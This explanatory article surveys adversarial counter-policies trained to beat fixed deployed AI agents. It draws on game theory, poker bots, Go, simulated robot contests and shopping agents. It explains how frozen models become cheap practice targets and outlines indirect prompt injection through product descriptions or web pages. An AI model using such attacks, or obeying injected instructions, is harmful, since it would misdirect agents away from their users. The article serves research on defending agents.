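# Targeted counter-policies against a known deployed AI agent

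## Background: fixed agents and the opponents who study them

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its situation and choosing an action. Examples include a chess engine and a program that books flights through a web browser. An agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action based on what it has observed.

Many agents now deal with people and programs whose interests differ from their users'. For example, some retailers accept AI agents that buy on a consumer's behalf, while others, including Amazon, block them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). A seller who knows which agent to expect could practise against it and keep whatever works. The result would be a counter-policy, also called an adversarial policy, which is trained to do well against one particular agent, whether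 or not it does well against others. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained one against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings but lost to human amateurs.

Research on the subject calls the fixed agent the victim, and whoever is trying to beat or misdirect it the adversary.

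### Learning by trial and reward

A simple policy can be a table that lists an action for every situation. Most modern policies are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Reinforcement learning is a way to improve a policy when nobody can write down the right actions in advance. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward.

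Noughts and crosses shows the mechanism on a small scale. The learner keeps one number for each position, its current estimate of the chance of winning from there, and starts with 0.5 for every undecided position. Mostly it moves to the position with the highest number, though now and then it tries something else. After a move it adjusts the number for the earlier position towards the number for the later one:

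$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the estimate for position $s$, and $\alpha$ is a small fraction that sets how fast the estimates change. Over many games, wins raise the estimates for the positions that led to them. If the opponent's habits never change and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the learner eventually learns the best possible moves against that opponent.

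The moves that a reinforcement learner finds against a fixed opponent need not be the best moves in general. Suppose the opponent always blunders in a position that a competent player would win in its place. A cautious expert would avoid that position, but the learner seeks it out because it has done well there before. This behavior is already a counter-policy, and ordinary reinforcement learning produces it without special design as long as the opponent stays the same.

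Developers of game programs usually want a policy that does well against everybody. They often use self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or past versions of itself, so that its opposition improves as it does. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) credits the method with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games, but warns that it can settle on a suboptimal strategy. Self-play corrects mistakes that the copies punish, but others can survive into the finished agent. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to remove the easy exploits, so any that remain should be hard to find, which makes the adversary's opportunity to search for them important.

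### Why a deployed agent is an unusual target

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. This is sensible engineering, but it simplifies the adversary's problem. When two learners play each other, each faces a moving target. When one of them is frozen, its choices become part of the environment, much like the friction of the floor in a robot contest. In symbols, let $T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ give the odds of what happens next when the adversary takes action $a_\alpha$ and the victim takes action $a_\nu$ in situation $s$. If the victim always draws its action from the same policy $\pi_\nu$, the adversary faces

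$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s),$$

which is a one-player problem. The adversary does not need to know $\pi_\nu$. It can learn by trial, as the noughts-and-crosses player did.

Companies that sell access to language models offer their customers similar stability. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to not updating the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and gives each updated version a new name. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation for the model of that name, OpenAI offers fixed snapshots so that "performance and behavior remain consistent". This stability is useful to businesses that have built software around a model, and equally useful to anyone studying the model in order to beat it.

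The promise has limits. Anthropic adds that the software around the weights can change, including the safety classifiers and the code that samples each answer, and that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. New models also arrive quickly. Guinness (2026), in *OpenAI models*, puts the first GPT-6 models about two months after the GPT-5.6 series, which came less than three months after GPT-5.5. But old versions remain available much longer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was available for one year, from February 2025 to February 2026, and Claude Haiku 3 for a little over two, according to the dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. An adversary may therefore have many months with one fixed target. Once a product moves to a newer model, practice against the old one helps only if the attack also works on its successor, a property known as transfer.

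Practicing against a model is also cheap. OpenAI charges $10 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) that GPT-6 Astra reads and $50 for every million it writes. An encounter in which the model reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 therefore costs about 15 cents, and a thousand of them cost about $150. Customers on the lowest listed tier may send 5,000 requests a minute. But this is practice against the model alone. A finished shopping agent also has its maker's instructions and tools, which may change how it behaves.

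Wide deployment also exposes many customers to the same behaviour. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, nearly all of which rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. A weakness in one model could therefore recur in products that look unrelated, although each product's own instructions and safeguards might remove it.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so it is less clear how similar a single model's answers are from one occasion to the next. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions and compared their meanings numerically. In 79% of cases the average similarity was above 0.8, while randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong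 Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy, because any two answers to the same question will resemble each other. They find that a fairer comparison explains much but not all of the effect.

The dispute matters less to an adversary, who only needs the odds of each action to stay the same. Randomness protects a player only if the odds are right. For example, someone who randomly picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each is unpredictable in any single round, but an opponent who always plays paper will win twice as many rounds as they lose.

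### What counts as a counter-policy

Much research on attacking trained agents has let the attacker alter the victim's observations directly, for example by adding faint noise to a camera image. A counter-policy can influence those observations only through actions that any participant could take. Gleave and colleagues give two examples. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping into the road, but cannot edit individual pixels or make a building vanish. A trader can place orders that show up in a rival program's market data, but cannot rewrite a third party's orders.

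A counter-policy is also different from a better player. If a more efficient training method produced a stronger Go program than KataGo in a fraction of the time, the result might be important, but Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call it an attack. They look for a non-transitive cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary opponent, and the ordinary opponent beats the adversary. Such a cycle suggests that the adversary wins by exploiting a specific weakness in the victim, not through general skill. They also record how much computing the adversary needs, to rule out the trivial case of a program that wins because it trained or searched for longer.

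This is a problem for anyone buying or certifying an agent, because ratings and leaderboards summarise how it does against the usual field of opponents. If none of those opponents has prepared specifically for the agent, it can have an excellent rating and still be almost certain to lose to someone who has.

### How much the adversary can see

How well an adversary can prepare depends on its access to the victim. An adversary with white-box access can see the victim's weights. Anyone who downloads an openly published model has this access. An adversary with gray-box access can run the victim on any input but cannot see its weights. The owner of a commercial Go program has this access if they can set up any board position and see the program's response, but not its weights. An adversary with black-box access sees only what the victim does in ordinary use, like a shopkeeper watching customers'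 shopping agents.

The meanings of these labels vary between authors. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses gray-box for any partial knowledge between the two extremes, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. Its black-box attackers may send queries to the model. By that definition, a paying customer who can submit any text to a language model has black-box access, but the same customer has gray-box access in the narrower sense that Wang and colleagues use. This report uses gray-box in that narrower sense from here on.

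An adversary can also have more access to some parts of an agent than to others. A retailer might rent the underlying model and test it freely, but see the finished shopping agent only when it visits the shop. To learn from those visits, the retailer must recognise the agent, and Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents they studied do not disclose by default that they are AI.

### Agents that read and write text

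A Go program receives a board position and returns a move, but a language-model agent works in a less orderly setting. As NIST describes it, software repeatedly takes the model's output, uses it to carry out a step of the task, and feeds the result back to the model as text. The steps can include running code, searching the web and operating a computer, all of which OpenAI lists among GPT-6 Astra's tools. The goal may be as loose as "make money", which Staufer and colleagues give as an example of the high-level objectives an agent should be able to pursue. There is also no agreed score. A Go program wins or loses, but if a shopping agent pays 8% too much for a decent kettle, people could reasonably disagree about whether anyone exploited it.

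Open-ended text also creates a weakness that board games lack. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text. NIST traces many security problems in language-model applications to this fact and compares it to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which a database executes commands typed into a form. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing instructions in material the agent reads, so that the agent follows them instead of its user. In the indirect form, the attacker never talks to the agent and only needs to control something it will read, such as a web page or a document. NIST also describes a direct form, in which the attacker is the system's main user and tries to override the developer's instructions.

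Prompt injection makes it harder to distinguish acting in a shared environment from tampering with an agent's inputs. Any seller can write a product description, which goes straight into the shopping agent's input and might work as an instruction. A Go player can influence KataGo's input only by placing stones, which cannot instruct it. Attacks on language-model agents therefore include some that resemble skilful play, such as driving a hard bargain, and others that resemble tampering, and results about one kind do not automatically apply to the other.

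### The question and the evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on how vulnerable an agent becomes when it is widely deployed and behaves much the same way for everyone. Mathematical theory can establish how much an opponent could gain from knowing a policy in full, though exact calculation is feasible only in small games. Experiments with game agents measure what trained adversaries achieve in practice, and they are the easiest to interpret because winning is clearly defined. Experiments with language-model agents are closer to current products, but their results depend on how the researcher defines success. Studies of copying a model from its answers are relevant because an adversary with a working copy can practise against it in private. Public matches, markets and live services show what happens outside the laboratory, although someone who finds a profitable weakness has a strong incentive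 to keep it secret. Developers have published little evidence so far. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented, only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

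## Theory: how far a known policy can be exploited

When two players have directly opposed interests, game theory can say exactly how much an opponent could gain from knowing a policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Let $u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu)$ be the adversary's average score when it plays policy $\pi_\alpha$ against the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$. A best response is a policy that makes this score as high as possible while the victim's policy stays fixed:

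$$b(\pi_\nu) \in \arg\max_{\pi_\alpha} u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu)$$

A high score for the best response does not prove that the victim has a weakness, because some games favour one side. The right comparison is with the game value, which is what the adversary would score if the victim had chosen the safest possible policy:

$$v_\alpha^* = \min_{\pi_\nu} \max_{\pi_\alpha} u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu)$$

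A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees its owner at least the game value against every opponent. Exploitability is the amount by which the best response beats that benchmark:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_\nu) = u_\alpha(b(\pi_\nu), \pi_\nu) - v_\alpha^*$$

The rock-paper-scissors player from earlier picks rock half the time and the other two a quarter each. A win scores one point, a loss minus one and a tie zero. Constant paper earns $0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times (-1) = 0.25$ points a round on average, constant rock earns nothing, and constant scissors loses 0.25, so paper is the best response. The game's value is zero, so the player's exploitability is 0.25, or about 250 points over a thousand rounds. A player who picks each option a third of the time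 has an exploitability of zero and could publish that policy without losing anything on average.

Researchers often report a related number, NashConv, for a pair of policies. It adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \left[ u_i(b(\pi_{-i}), \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi) \right]$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ is the policy of player $i$'s opponent. If both players favour rock as above, each could gain 0.25 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 0.5. Many papers divide NashConv by the number of players and call the result exploitability.

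### What a trained adversary can prove

Computing an exact best response requires a calculation over the whole game. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports that this is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about $10^{14}$ decision points. No-limit hold'em, with about $10^{160}$, and Go, with about $10^{170}$, are far too large.

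The alternative is to train an adversary. The best possible policy in the one-player problem that a fixed victim creates is exactly the best response. Real training stops short of perfection and yields some other policy $\hat\pi_\alpha$. But this is still a legal way to play, so it cannot score more on average than the best response does:

$$u_\alpha(\hat\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) \le u_\alpha(b(\pi_\nu), \pi_\nu)$$

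A trained adversary's average winnings minus the game value are therefore a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, up to sampling error. An adversary's failure to win is only weak evidence that the victim is hard to exploit.

Timbers and colleagues ran into this with a chess program they had trained. Their adversary beat an early version of the program but not later ones. They suspect that the adversary never won a game it could start learning from, in which case its failure would reflect the training more than the strength of the chess program. *NashDreamer* (2026), which presents a method for learning games with hidden information, uses a check for such failures. A best response should do at least as well against a policy as that policy does against itself, so if a trained adversary does worse, the search has not found a best response. An adversary that passes the check may still fall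 short of one.

Small games allow a stricter test, because researchers can compare the trained adversary with the exact answer. Timbers and colleagues used Leduc poker, which has only six cards, and Liar's Dice, in which players bluff about hidden dice. Against a victim that moved at random, an adversary that kept a separate estimate for every situation achieved 99.6% of the exact NashConv in Leduc poker and 97.4% in Liar's Dice. With a neural network, which larger games require, the figures fell to 85.9% and 94.2%. Against victims trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method, the network achieved 93.3% and 96.8%. In the final version of the paper, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) added victims that roughly approximated an equilibrium in small card games and versions of the board game Scotland Yard. Against these victims, the adversary achieved between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact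 figure.

So the method works in games where its results can be checked. It is less clear how close it comes to a best response in large games, such as those against AlphaZero-style Go programs in the same study. The method also requires at least gray-box access, because the adversary's search used the victim's own policy to infer which hidden cards the victim probably held and how it would reply.

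The Leduc experiment also shows that testing a policy against an ordinary strong opponent may reveal little about how exploitable it is. A nearly perfect policy beat the trained victim but won only 30% of what a best response could have won. Equilibrium play limits a player's own losses but is not designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, playing uniformly at random only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

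### Hidden weaknesses in competition poker programs

An early demonstration on programs that were strong by the usual standards came from no-limit poker. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, a method that needs little computation. It plays real hands against the program and keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands the program might hold. Each time the program acts, the method updates these probabilities based on how likely the program would have been to act that way with each hand. It then makes the bet with the best expected result, crudely assuming that nobody will bet again.

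Local best response won more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of poker's two compulsory opening bets) from each of the four programs tested, including the second- and third-placed entrants in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. A player who folded every hand would lose only 750 thousandths per hand. Matches among that year's top three entrants were all decided by less than 24 thousandths per hand.

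Most of this loss came from a simplification. The full game was too large to solve, so developers solved a smaller version that treated similar hands as identical. The programs lost heavily even when local best response used only bet sizes they were built to handle, which points to the grouping of hands as the main cause. A program can be close to perfect in its simplified game and very exploitable in the real one. *PokaiTrainer* (2026), on an agent for competitive Pokémon battles, draws the same distinction. In the simplified game that the agent solves before it acts, an informed opponent gained an average of just 0.0004 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the paper notes that this figure does not cover what the simplification leaves out.

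The results for Slumbot, the 2016 runner-up, show how much a lower bound can depend on the search. The table combines figures from Lisý and Bowling with one from Timbers and colleagues, who tested a reproduction of Slumbot.

| Search used against Slumbot | Won per hand (thousandths of a big blind) |
|---|---|
| Local best response, fold or call only | 522 |
| Local best response, 56 bet sizes in every round | 763 |
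| Trained adversary, pot-sized or all-in bets | 1,259 |
| Local best response, 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds only | 3,763 |
| Local best response, pot-sized or all-in bets in the last two rounds only | 4,020 |

Local best response did much better when it had to wait before betting, because it otherwise bet too early and caused the program to fold. The first two rows alone would have missed most of the program's weakness. The method failed against another program, which did not group hands together. It lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, although a full best response with the same bet sizes would have won 90.

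Competition rankings can be a poor guide to how exploitable a program is. Slumbot beat the third-placed program, Act1, in the competition but lost more to local best response. *DeepStack* (2017), which introduced a poker program of that name, reports that in limit hold'em, where researchers can calculate exploitability, it has no discernible relationship to head-to-head results.

### Why self-play can leave weaknesses

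A program can play millions of games against itself and still have a serious weakness. The main theoretical reason is that games can contain non-transitive cycles. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains that self-play relies on the assumption that a policy which beats the latest version also beats the earlier ones. This assumption is false in rock-paper-scissors. A learner that always plays rock improves by switching to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock, so it ends where it began even though each new policy beats the one before.

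How much this matters depends on how common such cycles are among strong players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents general skill and width represents the number of cycles at that level. The top is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, so mediocre players can have many styles that counter one another, while the best players differ mostly in skill.

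The argument includes a proof that long cycles exist. In a long game, two players can use their early moves as a code to tell each other which strategy they are following, then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a huge cycle. By this reasoning, Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. No serious player would use these strategies, so the researchers place them in the wide middle of the spinning top.

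The claim about strong players rests on experiments that recorded which programs beat which, using about 1,000 programs of varying strength for each of several games. The cycles were largest among players of middling strength and smaller among stronger players, although some remained among the best players of Go on a 3×3 board. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in real-world data from Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

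This offers the developer of a very strong agent only limited reassurance, because KataGo, human amateurs and the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained form a cycle of this kind. In the simplest version of the spinning-top model, every player at a higher level beats every player below it, so all three would have to belong to the same level. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that real games do not fit this model exactly. They also use a looser grouping in which a stronger group beats a weaker one as a whole, but a weak specialist can still beat a champion. Their board-game samples consisted of ordinary search programs, none trained to beat a particular opponent, so the experiments were unlikely to find such a specialist.

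Proofs that self-play converges to an equilibrium apply only in limited cases. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that self-play provably converges in zero-sum games where both players see everything, such as chess and Go. With hidden information, it can cycle and produce policies that are easy to exploit. Even for Go, a proof about an idealised learner does not carry over to a neural network that has seen a tiny fraction of all positions. The final paper by Timbers and colleagues points out that self-play exposes an agent to a particular range of play, and that a legal but unusual opponent can take it outside that range. Other proofs apply to the average of all the policies used during training, so they give no guarantee for a developer who releases only the last policy.

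Self-play may still make an agent harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports training adversaries against saved versions of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The adversaries won about 1.0 units a round from a version with very little training, but only about 0.25 from more advanced ones. These winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability, so the smaller figure might partly reflect weaknesses that had become harder to find. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, avoided that ambiguity by calculating exact exploitability in five large games. Across more than 7,000 training runs, specialised methods developed because of self-play's supposed failures did no better than simpler general-purpose ones.

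### Whether an agent that keeps learning is safer

If a deployed agent can be exploited because its policy is fixed, an obvious remedy is to let it keep learning. Theorists have studied this remedy in the worst case, where the opponent knows the agent's learning algorithm and can plan around it.

The usual standard for a learner is regret, the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned from the best single action, with the opponent's moves unchanged. If the opponent plays $a_t$ and the learner plays $b_t$ in round $t$, regret after $T$ rounds is

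$$R_T = \max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_\nu(a_t, b) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_\nu(a_t, b_t)$$

where $u_\nu$ is the learner's score. A no-regret algorithm keeps the average, $R_T/T$, shrinking towards zero whatever the opponent does. A popular example is multiplicative weights, which makes an action exponentially more likely the better it would have done so far. A parameter $\eta$ sets how strongly it reacts.

In zero-sum games this works well. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that an opponent's average winnings against a no-regret learner cannot stay above the game value in the long run. There can still be a profit along the way. From the bounds in Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, the most that a fully informed opponent can gain from multiplicative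 weights beyond the game value is

$$\frac{\log m}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2}$$

where $m$ is the number of actions the learner can choose from. For rock-paper-scissors with $\eta = 0.01$ and 10,000 rounds, this comes to about 160 points. The fixed player who favours rock would lose about 2,500 over the same period.

The protection is weaker in trade and negotiation, which are not zero-sum because both sides can gain from a deal. The benchmark in such games is the Stackelberg value, the most the opponent could earn by publicly committing to one fixed policy and letting the learner respond as well as it can. Deng and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, an opponent can always get arbitrarily close to this value against a no-regret learner. Against many common algorithms, including multiplicative weights, it can sometimes get much more.

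Their example is a small game in which the opponent chooses a row and the learner a column. Each cell gives the opponent's score and then the learner's, and $\varepsilon$ is a very small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, $\varepsilon$ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value for the opponent is zero. If it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the opponent loses 2 points a round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no reply gives it a positive average. The opponent can do better by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. During the first half, the learner settles on Left and the opponent scores about zero. After the switch, Left's small lead quickly disappears. The learner's best reply is now Middle, but Middle did so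 badly in the first half that its total stays below zero until the very end. The learner therefore plays Right, whose total is exactly zero, and the opponent gains 2 points a round for almost the whole second half. Over the whole game the opponent averages about 1 point a round, while no fixed policy could average more than zero.

The learner can be exploited because it judges each action by its entire history, which the opponent has shaped in advance. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) cites earlier work in which a seller in repeated auctions uses a similar scheme to take nearly all the value from a buyer who learns this way.

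A stricter kind of learning prevents this. A no-swap-regret algorithm ensures that, for each action, no single replacement would have done much better on the rounds in which it chose that action. The learner in the example fails this condition, because Middle beats Right on nearly all the rounds in which it played Right. Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can average more than the Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner in the long run. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, prove that nothing weaker is enough in general. For any algorithm that can incur a swap regret of $R$, some game lets an opponent earn $R/2$ more than the Stackelberg total.

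Later work has found several complications:

- The protection can take a very long time to arrive, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026).
- If the learner has private information, such as how much a buyer is willing to pay, ordinary swap regret is no longer sufficient. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, identify a stronger condition that is both necessary and sufficient, and show that efficient algorithms can meet it.
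- Several learners can be open to manipulation as a group even when each of them has no swap regret. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, give the example of sellers on a marketplace whose owner can study all their pricing algorithms. They construct algorithms that protect the group, but these must solve for a Nash equilibrium in every round, and the authors show that no fast general method exists under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

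Computational complexity also limits the opponent. Assos and colleagues (2025) proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can find a nearly optimal plan against multiplicative weights in every game. This is weak protection in practice, because an opponent can profit without the best plan, and efficient plans are already known for some auctions and contracts.

These results concern learners that update after every round, which a language model with frozen weights does not do. Products that adapt to their users may be closer to the theory. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a language-model agent trained to influence how another learned in simple repeated games could do so through play alone. An agent that keeps learning is therefore no longer a permanently fixed target, but an opponent may be able to steer what it learns.

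The same theory suggests that a fixed policy is sometimes an advantage. In a Stackelberg game, a player who commits to the best policy available does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, provided that the other player plays a best response and breaks ties in the first player's favour. For example, sellers might make better offers to a shopping agent if they know it never pays above a certain price. This advantage depends on the policy being good, and a fixed policy also commits the agent to any flaws that went unnoticed.

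### What exploitability leaves out

Exploitability measures how badly a policy does in the worst case, regardless of how hard that case is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess player who loses to one particularly clever line of play with a player who always resigns. Both lose every game against a best response, so both have the highest possible exploitability despite their difference in skill.

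They also suggest measuring how much training an adversary needs before it starts to win. In Leduc poker, they compared a player who always folds with a policy from an early stage of an equilibrium-finding algorithm. The two had almost identical exact exploitabilities, 1 and 1.01, but the adversary took longer to learn to exploit the early-stage policy. For a deployed agent, this difference could determine whether anyone finds the weakness, particularly if opponents have little access to the agent. The amount of training needed is a less stable measure than exploitability, because a better training method or a lucky start can make a hard-to-find weakness easy to find.

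## Experiments in simulated robot contests and video games

Only an experiment can show how much training an adversary needs against a particular victim. Gleave and colleagues took agents that other researchers had trained, froze them, and let an adversary learn from scratch by playing against them. Later studies have mostly followed their design.

### Winning without standing up

The victims were simulated robots that had learned to compete in pairs inside MuJoCo, a physics simulator. There were four contests:

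- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it.
- Kick and Defend is a penalty kick between two humanoids.
- In Sumo Humans, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and the one still standing after the other falls wins.
- Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

Each victim had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps, against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent. The adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. It had only black-box access to the victim but could play unlimited games against it.

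In You Shall Not Pass, the best of five adversaries won 86% of its games, while the normal opponent from self-play won 47%. The adversary never stood up but dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversaries in Kick and Defend also stayed on the ground. That tactic loses at once in Sumo Humans, so the adversary there learned to kneel in the centre of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The kneeling adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, fewer than ordinary trained opponents did.

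Replacing the normal blocker with the adversary raised the blocker's win rate by 39 percentage points, so self-play had not brought the pair close to an equilibrium. Gleave and colleagues suggest that self-play can stop at a local equilibrium, where no small change of policy helps either player. Small adjustments are unlikely to turn a blocker that stands and pushes into one that lies down. The adversary's training started from a random policy, so it could reach a different strategy.

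### Why the runner falls over

The victim's unfamiliarity with odd behavior does not by itself explain its losses in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo contests. The researchers tried one opponent that moved at random and another that lay limp, and each won less than 1% of those games. In Kick and Defend, however, these two opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time, which makes the adversary's success there less impressive.

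In a second test, the researchers replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position and changed nothing else. This handicapped the runner against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. Against the adversary, however, the runner went from losing 86% of games to winning 99%. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner saw, since a body lying on the floor did not physically obstruct a runner that could not see it. The results also form a non-transitive cycle: the adversary beats the normal runner, the normal runner does better than the blinded one against an ordinary blocker, and the blinded runner beats the adversary.

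If the attack works through the victim's observations, it should work better when the adversary controls more of them. The sumo results fit this prediction. It takes 24 numbers to describe the joint positions of a humanoid opponent and 15 for a four-legged "ant" robot, and the adversaries did much worse against ants. But a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple, so the size of the observation may not explain the whole difference.

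The researchers also recorded the activity of each victim's policy network against a normal opponent, fitted a statistical model to it, and used the model to measure how unusual the activity was against other opponents. It was most unusual against the adversary, but nearly as unusual against a randomly moving opponent, which the runner beats almost every time. Unusual activity shows that the victim is in an unfamiliar situation, but it does not explain why only some unfamiliar opponents defeat it.

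### Stronger ways to train an adversary

Gleave and colleagues' adversary tried only to raise its own score. In a strictly zero-sum game that is the same as lowering the victim's, but many video games also reward players for intermediate achievements such as gathering resources. An adversary can collect those rewards without hurting anyone. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, therefore trained adversaries to maximise the difference

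$$V_\alpha - V_\nu$$

where $V_\alpha$ is the adversary's expected total reward and $V_\nu$ the victim's. This requires the adversary to know the victim's reward as the game goes on. In the strategy game StarCraft II, the new method won 98% of games against a fixed victim, and the older method won 31%.

The new adversary's success may not have come entirely from exploiting a weakness. When Guo and colleagues hid the adversary from the StarCraft victim, the share of games in which the victim avoided defeat rose from 2% to only 24%. Against the older kind of adversary, the same change raised it from 64% to 98%. The new adversary still won most games against a victim that could not see it, so it may have won partly by being a better player.

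In Sumo Ants, Guo and colleagues kept a rule that a player who falls out of the arena without touching its opponent gets a draw, and their adversary learned to exploit it by jumping out. The adversary hardly ever won, but it avoided defeat in about 88% of games. Hiding it from the victim made almost no difference. Because the fault lies in the contest's rules, retraining the victim could not be expected to fix it.

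Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the adversary a model of its victim by training one network to predict the victim's next action and another to predict its next observation. The adversary earned extra reward for moves predicted to change the victim's action a lot but its observation only a little. This reward counted for more when the victim's predicted action depended strongly on the adversary's movements, which the researchers used to estimate the victim's attention to the adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, the method raised the adversary's average win rate from about 50% to about 60%, and the adversary reached 50% after 11 million steps instead of 20 million. With random weights in place of the attention estimates, the win rate was only about 40%. The method needs more access, because the attacker must know what the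 victim observes.

These averages are far below the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported for the same contest, at least partly because their figure was the best of five runs. Averages are fairer for comparing training methods, but the best run matters more to anyone defending an agent, because a real adversary could train several policies and use only the best.

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, extended the modelling idea by training an imitator network alongside the adversary. A third network is trained to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the victim's, and the imitator is trained to fool it. At every step the imitator predicts the victim's next action, and the adversary receives this prediction as an extra observation. In the enhanced version, the imitator is also trained to lower the adversary's score, to compensate for having few examples of the victim's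 play early in training. The adversary still plays the real victim throughout, so the imitation can be useful without being exact.

The table gives the win rates that Bui and colleagues measured over 1,000 games against each victim. The second and third columns of figures are for the methods of Gleave and Guo, and the last is for the enhanced imitator.

| Contest | Normal opponent | Own reward only | Reward difference | Reward difference and imitator |
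|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 48% | 80% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 22% | 36% | 72% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 10% | 2% | 3% |

The imitator helped a great deal in Sumo Humans, somewhat in Kick and Defend, and not at all in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Ants, the two newer kinds of adversary mostly drew, while the older kind lost more than half its games.

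Bui and colleagues also blinded the trained adversaries by setting everything they observed about the victim to zero. In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1%, but the adversary trained by Gleave and colleagues' method still won 48% of games, down from 56%. It seems to have been performing a nearly fixed routine that the runner could not cope with. In Sumo Humans, blinding reduced the win rate of the adversary trained by the same method from 22% to zero. The enhanced adversary's win rate fell only from 72% to 66%, but it still received the imitator's predictions.

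A victim that changes might escape an adversary. Bui and colleagues prove a limit on how much a small change can help. Suppose that an update shifts the victim's choice probabilities by at most $\varepsilon$ in any situation, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Then the most that an adversary could earn against the victim falls by no more than

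$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\ln 2}\;\Delta_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

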